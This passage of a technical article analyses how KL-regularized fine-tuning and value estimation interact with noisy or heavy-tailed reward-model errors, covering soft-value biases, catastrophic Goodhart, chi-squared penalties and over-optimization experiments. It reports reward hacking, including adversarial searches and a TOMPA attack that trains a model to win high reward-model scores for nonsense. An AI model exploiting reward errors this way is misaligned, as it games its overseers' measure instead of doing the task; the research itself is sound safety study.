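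They point out that the bias does little harm to the choice between two actions if one is much better, since noise rarely reverses their order, or if they are almost equally good, since choosing the worse one loses little value. It does harm when the gap between them is about as large as the noise. But updates also carry inflated values from one state to another, so a clearly bad action can look good because it leads to states with overestimated values. Exploration partly corrects this, because the agent visits overrated states more often and those visits improve the estimates.

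Their algorithm, G-learning, replaces the maximum with a soft value relative to a simple prior policy, such as choosing at random. (They minimize costs and write β for the inverse of the coefficient used here.) The KL coefficient starts high, which keeps the updates close to a plain average over actions, then falls as data accumulate. A soft value is never higher than the maximum of the same estimates, so it is never a more optimistic estimate of the best action's value.

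The soft update can also be too pessimistic. Fox and colleagues use this to argue that, if the current estimates are unbiased, some coefficient β makes the update correct on average. With a very large β, the update uses the average over the prior policy, which is at most the value of the best action, so it is too low on average. With β = 0, it uses the hard maximum and is too high. Since the update changes continuously with β, it must be correct on average somewhere in between. The proof doesn't give a way to find this coefficient, which can differ from state to state and changes during learning.

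The soft value of noisy estimates can match the value of the best action on average and still overestimate the true soft value. In a small example, one action is worth 0 and the other −1, each estimate has an independent error of ±1, and the prior policy picks each action with equal probability. The hard maximum of the estimates averages 0.25, and their plain mean averages −0.5. At β ≈ 0.39, their soft value averages 0, which is the value of the best action. But the true soft value at that β is −0.24, because it includes the KL penalty for avoiding the worse action. The noise raises the estimate by 0.24, which happens to offset this penalty. The cancellation helps in Q-learning, where the goal is the value of the best action, but the goal in KL-regularized fine-tuning is the soft value itself, so the overestimate remains.

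Fox and colleagues tested G-learning on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent sometimes slides to a neighboring square. They lowered β in inverse proportion to the number of updates, after choosing the rate in five preliminary runs. When the penalty for each step was noisy, G-learning beat Q-learning and four other methods on bias, average error and the quality of the learned policy. Even the crude method of always averaging over random actions beat Q-learning at first, but it later lost that lead because its estimates were too pessimistic.

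The hard maximum of noisy estimates can, on average, equal a soft value up to a constant. The Gumbel distribution is a skewed bell-like curve that describes the largest of many random draws. If the estimates of n actions with true values Q_i have independent Gumbel errors with mean zero and scale β, their expected maximum is β log Σ exp(Q_i/β). This is the soft value for a uniform prior plus β log n. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) explains that an unregularized learner with such errors would, on average, make the same updates as a regularized one. In *Extreme Q-Learning*, Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) argue that repeated maximization pushes real errors toward a Gumbel distribution. In a simulated running task, they found that a standard algorithm's errors were skewed and closer to a Gumbel than to a Gaussian distribution. They caution that correlated errors may weaken the effect.

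### Small samples push the estimate down

Now suppose that the scores are exact but the algorithm can't try every continuation. The obvious approach is to let the reference policy finish the partial output N times and compute

V̂ = β log((1/N) Σ exp(r̂_i/β)).

The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of E_ref[exp(r̂/β) | x]. But the logarithm is concave, so an underestimate lowers V̂ more than an equally large overestimate raises it. V̂ is therefore too low on average.

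With a single sample, the logarithm undoes the exponential and V̂ is just the reward, whose average is the mean reward. The whole premium over the mean disappears. For larger samples, a second-order expansion gives a bias of about −β/(2N) times the squared relative spread of exp(r̂/β), meaning its variance divided by its squared mean. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, this is

bias ≈ −β (exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/(2N).

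With σ = β = 1 and 100 samples, the bias is only −0.009. The approximation requires the average of the exponentials to be fairly accurate, so N has to be far above exp(σ²/β²). With σ = 1, β = 0.5 and 8 samples, the approximation gives a bias of −1.67, which is impossible. V̂ is never below the sample mean, so the bias can't be below −1 here.

The exponential of a Gaussian variable has a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed even though the Gaussian is not. Estimating the lognormal's mean with a standard error of 10% takes 100(exp(σ²/β²) − 1) samples.

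| σ/β | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 170 |
| 2 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 810,000 |
| 4 | 890 million |

A 10% error in the average shifts the soft value by only about 0.1β, but the algorithm needs samples for every partial output it considers. At σ/β = 3, half of the true average comes from rewards more than three standard deviations above the mean, which occur about once in 740 samples. A set of 50 samples will usually contain none of them.

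Insurers face the same estimation problem when they set premiums. The lowest premium that a risk-averse insurer with exponential utility can accept is (1/α) log E[exp(α × loss)], which is the soft value formula with losses in place of rewards and α in place of 1/β. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, simulated insurers that set this premium from past losses. Highly risk-averse insurers charged far too little even with 500 observations. An underestimate is optimistic for an insurer, because it makes a risk look smaller than it is, but pessimistic for fine-tuning, because it makes a partial output look worse than it is.

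A common way to correct such a bias is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, measures how far the estimate is off in the new samples, and subtracts the difference. It fails here because resampling can't produce extreme losses that aren't in the data. Sadana and colleagues found that sampling from a distribution fitted by maximum likelihood didn't correct enough either. Their own methods fit a mixture of Gaussians with emphasis on either the tail or the distribution of the risk estimate. This reduces the bias, but the correction is only as accurate as the guess about the unseen tail. Sadana and colleagues also warn that choosing the decision with the lowest estimated risk adds a separate winner's curse.

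Noisy scores and small samples often occur together. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each score has fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and β = 1. The true soft value, relative to a mean reward of zero, is 0.5. The estimate averages 0 with one sample, about 0.61 with 100 samples, and 0.625 with unlimited samples. More samples reduce the downward bias from small samples but not the upward bias from noise, so an estimate that keeps rising with N isn't necessarily getting closer to the true value. The two biases cancel somewhere between 1 and 100 samples, but only by coincidence. Averaging several scores for the same response before taking the exponential reduces the noise bias.

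### Replacing the soft value with a mean

Finishing a half-denoised image many times takes a lot of compute, so many diffusion methods don't estimate the soft value. One replacement is the conditional mean reward, E_ref[r̂ | x], which a network can learn by regressing the rewards of finished outputs on partial outputs. The soft value is roughly this mean plus variance/(2β), so leaving out the variance term makes the estimate too low for any partial output whose final reward is still uncertain.

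Another replacement is the reward of the mean image. At every step, a diffusion model uses Tweedie's formula to predict the average of all the clean images that the noisy one could become, and the method scores this prediction. It needs no additional training or denoising steps, but the average of several sharp images is blurry, so the reward model scores a blurry image instead of one that the diffusion model might produce.

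The resulting bias depends on the curvature of the reward. To second order, the reward of the mean image exceeds the mean reward by −½ tr(HΣ), where Σ is the covariance of the possible clean images and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward. The estimate is too high if the reward has a local maximum at the mean image, because H is negative there, and too low if it has a local minimum.

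A one-dimensional example separates this error from the missing variance term. A noisy state becomes an "image" of −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the mean image is 0. The soft values use β = 0.5.

| Reward of image z | Soft value | Mean reward | Reward of mean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| z² | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − z² | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A linear reward has no curvature, and both replacements miss the variance premium. With z² and 1 − z², both outcomes have the same reward, so there is no premium and the conditional mean reward is exact, but the reward of the mean image is off by one point. In the last row, the algorithm would favor the state because of the reward of a blurred average that never occurs as a finished image.

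Li and colleagues tried both replacements in soft value-based decoding and compared the results with best-of-N selection, using about the same amount of computation. The table gives median rewards for four of their tasks. The docking score is a simulated measure of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and the DNA and RNA scores are predicted activity levels.

| Task | Pretrained model | Best-of-N | Conditional mean | Mean image |
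|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image aesthetics | 5.62 | 6.11 | 5.70 | 6.14 |
| Docking to the protein parp1 | 7.15 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 11.40 |
| DNA enhancers | 0.12 | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.35 |
| RNA regions | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.21 |

In theory the conditional mean is the better approximation, since it at least averages the rewards of real outputs. Yet scoring the mean image gave higher medians in three of these tasks, and for image aesthetics the conditional mean barely improved on the pretrained model. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how well the value network learned. The experiments are also a weak test of how accurately either method estimates the soft value, because Li and colleagues set β to zero and always kept the candidate with the highest estimate. In that limit the true soft value is the best reward still reachable, which can be far above the mean.

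The mean-image shortcut remains popular. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses it during fine-tuning because value networks for diffusion models are hard to train. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the estimators behind many fine-tuning methods and found that guidance from the mean image is severely biased at high noise, when the sample could still become many different images. Some methods add a small network to learn the missing correction, but Lee and colleagues found these corrections effectively negligible.

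Finishing the image and scoring the result avoids this bias but gives much noisier estimates. In a two-dimensional test problem with a known answer, Lee and colleagues found that looking only part of the way ahead could be more accurate than finishing every sample, for the same amount of computation. So it can be worth accepting some bias when samples are scarce.

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) presents a way to learn the conditional mean with little compute. It joins the front part of a diffusion model, which can process noisy images, to the back part of a pretrained reward model, which captures human preferences. A short round of training then adjusts the connection so that the combined network, given an image with added noise, predicts the reward model's score for the clean original. For one pair of models, this training took about 10 hours on a single GPU. Replacing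 mean-image scores with the network's predictions made one steering method 3.7 times as fast and halved its peak memory use.

The paper gives two reasons for learning the mean reward instead of the soft value. Training was more stable, and the mean reward and the soft value agree to leading order when the reward is scaled down, which corresponds to a large β. Guidance then points in nearly the same direction with either one, and methods that compare partial images rank them in nearly the same order. But the neglected term is variance/(2β), which grows as β falls and is largest at high noise. The second reason is therefore weakest for strong optimization and early denoising steps, where looking ahead matters most.

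Dropping the variance term removes the bonus for uncertain scores at intermediate steps, but also the legitimate bonus for partial outputs that the model can still steer toward a good ending. In the earlier example, one partial output always ends at 1 and another ends at 0 or 2. The conditional mean weights them equally instead of favoring the second by a factor of 3.76. Any fixed errors in the reward model still affect the mean.

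### Learning from exponentiated rewards

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects that both replacements leave an error that more data can't remove. Its alternative is to train a network h on the exponentiated rewards. Written for a general β, the loss is

Σ (exp(r̂_i/β) − h(x_i))².

The conditional mean of the target minimizes the expected squared error. Here the target is exp(r̂/β), so the network's output h(x) converges to E_ref[exp(r̂/β) | x], and β log h(x) converges to the soft value. The network learns from many similar partial outputs at once, so it doesn't need thousands of samples for each one.

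The lognormal targets still make training difficult. With Gaussian rewards, a mean of zero and σ/β = 3, the median target is 1 and the average is 90, but a reward three standard deviations above the mean produces a target of about 8,100. A few such samples dominate the loss. For this reason, Li and colleagues recommend regressing on the plain reward when β is very small. The Chernoff paper limits the network's outputs to a fixed range, which keeps them from growing too large but clips any soft value outside that range.

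Garg and colleagues use a different loss, called Gumbel regression:

E[exp((r̂ − h)/β) − (r̂ − h)/β − 1].

Setting the derivative of the Gumbel regression loss with respect to h to zero gives E[exp((r̂ − h)/β)] = 1, so h = β log E[exp(r̂/β)]. The network therefore learns the soft value directly, without a separate logarithm. The loss also depends only on the difference between the reward and the current estimate, so adding a constant to all the rewards of one partial output doesn't change its influence on training. If the network is instead trained with squared errors on exponentiated rewards, partial outputs with high soft values dominate.

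Gumbel regression doesn't remove the statistical biases. For a single state with N samples, the h that minimizes the loss is exactly the logarithm of the sample average, so it is biased low by the same amount as before. Garg and colleagues prove that exp(h/β) is unbiased, but h is only consistent, meaning it converges to the right value as N grows. Noise in the scores still raises the result because it passes through the exponential.

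The exponential in the loss can also make training unstable. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) addresses this by expanding the loss as a power series. If we keep only the first nonzero term, (r̂ − h)²/(2β²), the method reduces to ordinary squared-error regression, which estimates the conditional mean. Adding higher-order terms moves the estimate closer to the soft value but makes training less stable.

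For language models, *Q♯* (2025) trains a network to predict the distribution of rewards that the reference policy would get by finishing a partial text, then computes the soft value from that distribution. This works because text generation has no random transitions, so the soft value depends only on those rewards. The training targets stay fixed, whereas Q-learning trains on its own changing estimates and can pass errors from state to state. The same learned distribution works for any β, but the accuracy of the soft value still depends on how well the network has learned the upper tail.

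*Diamond Maps* instead speeds up sampling by training networks to turn a half-denoised image into random finished images. An algorithm can then average over many possible outcomes. The small-sample bias shrinks as the number of outcomes grows, but the effect of noise in the scores remains.

### Binary rewards

Rewards of 0 and 1 avoid the lognormal problem. The exponentiated reward then has only two possible values, 1 and exp(1/β). If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, the soft value is

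β log(1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1)),

and the squared relative spread of the exponentiated reward is never more than (1 − p)/p, however small β is. With p = 0.05, at most 1,900 samples are enough for a standard error of 10%.

Brantley and colleagues rely on this in their method for mathematics problems. They first draw 8 responses per problem from the reference policy and estimate the soft value V̂ from the logarithm of the average. They then fine-tune the model by least squares, so that β log(π/π_ref) matches r − V̂ for each new response. In their performance guarantee, the estimation error enters through the factor

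min(exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v_ref),

where v_ref is a lower limit on the success rate across all problems. The first term explodes as β falls, but the second doesn't.

Eight samples are still few for a hard problem. If p is 0.05, all eight responses are wrong 66% of the time, and V̂ is then zero. At β = 0.5, which Brantley and colleagues use for this step, the estimate averages 0.11, while the true soft value is 0.14. At β = 0.1, it averages 0.27, while the true value is 0.70. In their experiments with 1 to 32 samples per problem, accuracy rose with the number of samples and leveled off at about 8. Results also improved as they lowered β for the estimate toward 1/8. They suggest that an even lower β may produce overly optimistic values, since a single correct sample then pushes V̂ close to 1, a success rate the model may be unable to reach.

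The update step uses a much smaller β, so V̂ isn't the soft value of the objective being optimized. The harm is limited because V̂ is the same for all responses to a problem. When the responses come from the current model, an error in V̂ shifts all their targets equally, which affects how noisy the gradient is but not its average, so the error doesn't favor particular responses. Soft value-based decoding, however, chooses what to write next by comparing estimates for different partial outputs, so an error that is larger for some of them directly affects the choice.

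Binary rewards limit the variance of the estimate, but not the bias from wrong rewards. Suppose that none of the reference policy's responses to a problem is correct, but the answer checker wrongly accepts 5% of them, always the same ones. At β = 0.1 the soft value is 0.70, and more samples only make the estimate of this number more precise. Fine-tuning to the exponential tilt produces wrongly accepted responses 99.9% of the time, and the delivered value is −0.30, which is entirely KL penalty. Brantley and colleagues also tested leaving out problems on which all 8 samples failed, which cut training time by 28%. With this checker, about a third of such unsolvable problems would remain in the training set.

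If the checker instead accepts each response at random with probability 5%, the estimate again converges to 0.70. But every policy then has a mean score of 0.05, so the maximum of the regularized objective is also 0.05. The samples look the same in both cases, and only scoring the same responses again would distinguish them.

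## Reward errors with heavy tails

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, exp(r̂/β) grows faster than the probability shrinks as the score r̂ rises. The soft value is therefore infinite for every β, and the exponential tilt doesn't exist.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty doesn't limit the proxy reward if that reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean. For any target mean proxy reward and any positive bound on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the bound. The proof assumes that the policy's choices are the only source of randomness in the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, both of which hold for ordinary RLHF. It doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward.

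If the reward is instead light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the mean reward, and any gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, both results apply, so some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence, while their true reward is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

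### Building the policy

Let p_t be the probability that a reference response scores above t, and suppose that the mean score is zero.

1. The new policy usually answers like the reference policy. With a small probability δ, it instead draws from the reference responses that score above t.
2. A policy that always drew from those responses would have a KL divergence of log(1/p_t).
3. The divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. The ordinary part contributes nothing, so the new policy's divergence is at most δ log(1/p_t).
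4. The selected responses all score above t, so the mean proxy reward rises by at least δt.

Suppose that p_t = t⁻³ for large t. A score above a million then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the proxy reward rises by at least 100, and the divergence is at most 0.004 nats. Raising t and lowering δ in proportion gives the same gain with a smaller divergence.

| Threshold t | Weight δ | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
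|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻² | at least 100 | at most 0.28 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | at least 100 | at most 0.0041 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | at least 100 | at most 0.00006 |

With Gaussian scores and a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 100 would take 5,000 nats.

Each point of gain takes at most log(1/p_t)/t nats, and for heavy tails this ratio falls to zero as t grows. This also makes the soft value infinite, because responses above t contribute at least p_t exp(t/β) = exp(t/β − log(1/p_t)) to Z, and this bound grows without limit. The promised value therefore has no maximum.

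The mean true reward hardly changes. If the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, the policy with δ = 10⁻⁴ changes its mean by at most 0.0002. "Catastrophic" refers to the failure to improve, although one response in 10,000 could still do real harm. A developer who reads 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of seeing none of the selected responses, but they would be easy to find in a log of proxy scores because their scores could be around a million.

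### What training would converge to

Kwa and colleagues note that these low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which could also raise the true reward.

Even when the error has a maximum, the result can depend heavily on how the developer sets the penalty. Suppose the error is a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸ and otherwise zero, and true rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the error. With β fixed at 0.5, the exponential tilt produces almost only overrated responses, at a divergence of about 43 nats. Because the error is independent of the true reward, the average true reward still rises by 2, as it would with a perfect reward model. But responses this bizarre are unlikely to vary in quality the way ordinary ones do.

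Some developers instead adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. To hold it at 1 nat in this example, β has to rise to about 26,000. The overrated responses then make up 2.7% of the output and account for nearly all of the divergence. At such a large β, ordinary differences in quality have almost no influence, so the true reward rises by only 0.00004. With a perfect reward model, the same divergence would allow a gain of 1.41. Kwa and colleagues expected this outcome when the divergence is capped, reasoning that more extreme hacking raises the estimated reward more than higher quality does.

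Best-of-N selection can't produce the low-divergence policy, because it never makes a response more than N times as likely. Heavy-tailed errors still make it useless for large N, because it then selects the response with the largest error. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails than it does, the mean true reward returns to its level under the reference policy as the threshold rises.

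### Finite responses and the difficulty of finding them

A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses. Its rewards therefore have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. The soft value is finite too, but it can still be very large, as in the last example, where it is about 999,980 at β = 0.5.

In practice, extreme scores matter only if they are high enough for their rarity. For a response with reference probability p to dominate the output, its score must exceed ordinary scores by roughly β log(1/p). At β = 0.5 and p = 10⁻¹⁸, that is 21 points. If the developer squeezes all scores into the range from 0 to 1, no response can have such a lead. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting scores this way can distort the goal when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped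 rewards has no incentive to account for huge losses.

Training also has to find the extreme responses. Policy gradient methods learn only from responses the model samples. If a set of responses has probability 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference policy, a billion samples from that policy have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including any of them. But the policy changes during training and may reach these responses through a series of less unusual ones with rising scores. Search methods can also use the reward model's gradients to look for high-scoring text directly.

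Kwa and colleagues tried such a search on Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized reward model, using a technique developed to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The best sequence they found scored about 2.2, and its log-probability under the chat model Llama 2 was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward, at a divergence of 13.35 nats. For the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the top 1.6 in a million ordinary responses. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out sequences that would raise mean reward more for the same divergence.

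Reinforcement learning has since found more damaging sequences in a newer reward model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small language model with GRPO to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2, using an attack called TOMPA that can get high scores for nonsense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a Gaussian's, and a second reward model's rating of the text rose and then fell. The attack fed raw token IDs to the reward model and left out the prompt, which makes exploitation easier than in normal fine-tuning.

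### Tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of ordinary scores. They had Starling score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and had both Starling and a smaller reward model score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They compared the scores with a Gaussian distribution and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly a tail decays. The estimate should stabilize if the tail is heavy. Starling's scores for the Llama texts and the smaller model's scores for random tokens looked approximately Gaussian. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

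Later measurements mostly agree:

- Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 completions from each of several partial answers and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the distribution was often irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian.
- *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that the scores for a single prompt formed two overlapping Gaussians, with all three reward models that it used. It suggests that Bradley-Terry training causes this by separating preferred from rejected responses.
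- *BEACON* (2025) found roughly Gaussian scores with a Nemotron reward model. In the occasional skewed cases, the outliers were unusually low scores, which fine-tuning has no reason to exploit.

(Scores needn't be Gaussian to be light-tailed. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found clear departures from a Gaussian.)

These measurements are of scores, not errors. A light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely, since the true reward would have to cancel the extreme errors. The larger limitation is that a few thousand sampled responses contain no information about events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, or about the responses a heavily tuned model would write.

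Even with light tails, the highest scores can go to bad responses if their scores vary more, as in the earlier best-of-N results. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, applied six reward models to 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. If both groups are Gaussian, the best incorrect response overtakes the best correct one at about

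N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.3 respectively. The crossover is then at about 260 samples. Under the exponential tilt, the variance bonus derived earlier makes incorrect answers more common than in the reference policy when β is below about 0.35.

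The input format can determine whether correct or incorrect answers are overrepresented among the highest scores. Gui and colleagues examined the top 1% of scores that a Tulu reward model gave to answers to mathematics problems. Correct answers were overrepresented by 5 percentage points when the model received both the question and the answer, but underrepresented by 3 points when it received only the answer. The top-scoring answers in the second case were shorter and less likely to state a final result, so a preference for long answers can't explain the shortfall of correct ones.

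### The chi-squared penalty

The low-divergence policy makes some responses 10¹⁴ times as likely as before. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, which is only 32. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared ratio instead:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] − 1.

For the policy with t = 10⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁴, χ² is about δ²/p_t, or ten billion.

A limit on χ² also limits how much error a policy can exploit. Writing the average error under π as an average over the reference policy gives

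E_π[ε] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) ε].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

E_π[ε] ≤ √((1 + χ²) E_ref[ε²]).

The earlier KL-based bound requires the average of an exponential of the error to be finite, whereas this one requires only a finite average square. With p_t = t⁻³, the average square is finite, and a policy of the same kind with χ² = 1 and t = 10⁶ gains only about 0.001 points. But with p_t = t^(−1.5), the mean is finite and the average square is not, so catastrophic Goodhart returns. The gain at χ² = 1 is then at least 32 for t = 10⁶ and 1,000 for t = 10¹².

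For light-tailed errors, the chi-squared bound can be much looser than the KL bound. In the Gaussian example with a divergence of 2.5 nats, χ² is 147 and the chi-squared bound on the exploited error is about 6.1, compared with a KL bound of 1.12 and an actual error of 0.5.

The penalty also changes the shape of the optimal policy. If the developer subtracts (β/2)χ², which is close to β times the KL divergence for small changes, the best policy is

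π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, r̂(y) − λ)/β,

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight of a response now rises linearly with its score, and low-scoring responses get no weight at all. A straight line gives equal credit for equal errors up and down, so noise brings a group no advantage until some of its scores fall below λ. In the example with errors of ±1 on half of the reference probability mass, the noisy half ends up with these shares:

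| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A chi-squared penalty can therefore remove the preference for noisy estimates when β is large. When β is small, it doesn't help here, because the overrated responses already have a quarter of the probability and can gain most of it without a large ratio.

### Guarantees and costs

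Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this idea into an algorithm called χPO. It changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which corresponds to penalizing both divergences. (A pure chi-squared penalty can set probabilities to zero, which breaks DPO's link between the policy and the reward.)

They compare the tuned policy with any policy π* that the developer might have wanted. Let C = 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref), which measures how poorly the reference responses cover π*. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants, the tuned policy's mean true reward falls short of that of π* by at most about

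√(C/n) + βC + 1/(βn).

The first term comes from limited data about π*, the second from the penalty for moving toward it, and the third from the error that the tuned policy exploits. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, a policy with coverage C′ can exploit an error of at most s√C′, where s² is the average squared error on reference responses. The penalty subtracts βC′, and s√C′ − βC′ is at most s²/(4β) for any policy. With a KL penalty, however, the guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training might choose.

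Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a safe response worth 0.5 and two rare ones worth 1 and 0. The reference policy produces the safe response half the time and each rare one with probability 1/(2n), so the data may well include neither rare response, and the reward model may swap their values. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, a policy tuned with a KL penalty gives the worthless response 96% of the time, compared with 0.6% under a pure chi-squared penalty of (β/2)χ².

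This caution applies to good responses as well. Raising an excellent response from one in a million to 50% takes about 6 nats of KL divergence but a χ² divergence of 250,000. The best β also depends on C, which the developer doesn't know, and choosing β without knowing C weakens the guarantee from √(C/n) to C/√n. For rewards between 0 and R, the constants include a factor of exp(2R), or about 22,000 for R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model, which must be correct for the guarantee to hold. They prove that if preferences can be cyclic, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the desired policy.

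They tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts with a model of a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO holds up far better when the developer trains too long or sets β too low. But it adds a second penalty at the same β, so it always regularizes more than DPO, and with the best settings for each method the difference is within the margin of error.

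Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached a similar result for reinforcement learning. They prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward that requires only the variances of the two rewards and their correlation ρ on reference outputs. Measured in standard deviations, the improvement is at least

(1/ρ) × (improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)).

With ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, any proxy improvement above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees an improvement in true reward. In the RLHF experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward, having a penalty mattered much more than which penalty was used. The median true reward was 16.37 before tuning, 9.16 after tuning without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty, and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty.

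Zhang and colleagues looked for a larger difference by making the rewards heavy-tailed. They raised proxy scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, and trained with penalties based on Rényi divergences, which equal the KL divergence at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. With a KL penalty, the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, but with orders 2 to 10 it rose and leveled off. Orders 2 and 4 also prevented the decline in the TOMPA attack. However, the 8th power turns a score of 3 into 6,561 while β stays at 1, so the experiment also tests what happens when the penalty is very weak relative to the reward.

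Their theorem bounds the reward when the Rényi divergence is capped, but the experiments subtract β times the divergence from the reward. This penalized objective still has no maximum when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability p_t. Sampling from the reference policy and keeping only those responses gives a policy with a Rényi divergence of log(1/p_t) at every order. If p_t = t⁻³, its average reward is at least t, while its penalty is only 3β log t. Subtracting (β/2)χ² without the logarithm makes the penalty about βt³/2, which grows faster than the reward.

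## What experiments on reward over-optimization show

A tuned model that scores high on the proxy reward and low on the true one has exploited errors in the reward model, but the gap doesn't show what kind of errors. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. If developers repeated its whole training process with fresh preference data and every new reward model overrated long answers, the error would be bias. If some overrated them and others underrated them, the error would be variance. Fine-tuning uses only one reward model, in which both kinds of error are fixed, and it exploits them in the same way.

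A loss that grows with the variance of the errors while the bias stays the same would be evidence that fine-tuning favors noisy estimates. Changing the KL coefficient β gives a further check. Suppose the errors affect half of the reference probability mass. A shared bias of b raises the log-odds of that half by b/β. Many independent Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ raise them by σ²/(2β²). Halving β therefore doubles the effect of the bias but quadruples the effect of the variance. The table gives the affected half's share of the probability mass after tuning.

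| β | Shared bias of 0.25 | Independent errors, σ = 0.5 | Fresh noise, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes a policy gradient method that gets a new score for every sample. An experiment at β = 0.5 alone could not separate the bias from the variance.

Mean squared error, the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy, doesn't distinguish shared bias from independent errors either. Tang, Chen and He (2026) apply the earlier chi-squared bound on the exploited error in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, and that bound depends on the reward model's accuracy only through its mean squared error. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so a shared bias of 0.5 counts the same as independent errors with σ = 0.5. At β = 1, however, that bias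 would raise the affected share to 0.62, while the independent errors would raise it only to 0.53.

### Gold reward models

Researchers need to know the true reward to measure errors, but human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead of people, and many later experiments copy this design. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model learns from the labels. A policy or a selection rule then optimizes the proxy, and the gold model scores the result. However, flaws that the gold model and the proxy share don't show up as errors.

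Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs and always preferred the response that it scored higher. The labels therefore contained no random noise, and all the errors came from limited data, limited capacity and the training itself. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold reward:

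- best-of-N: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

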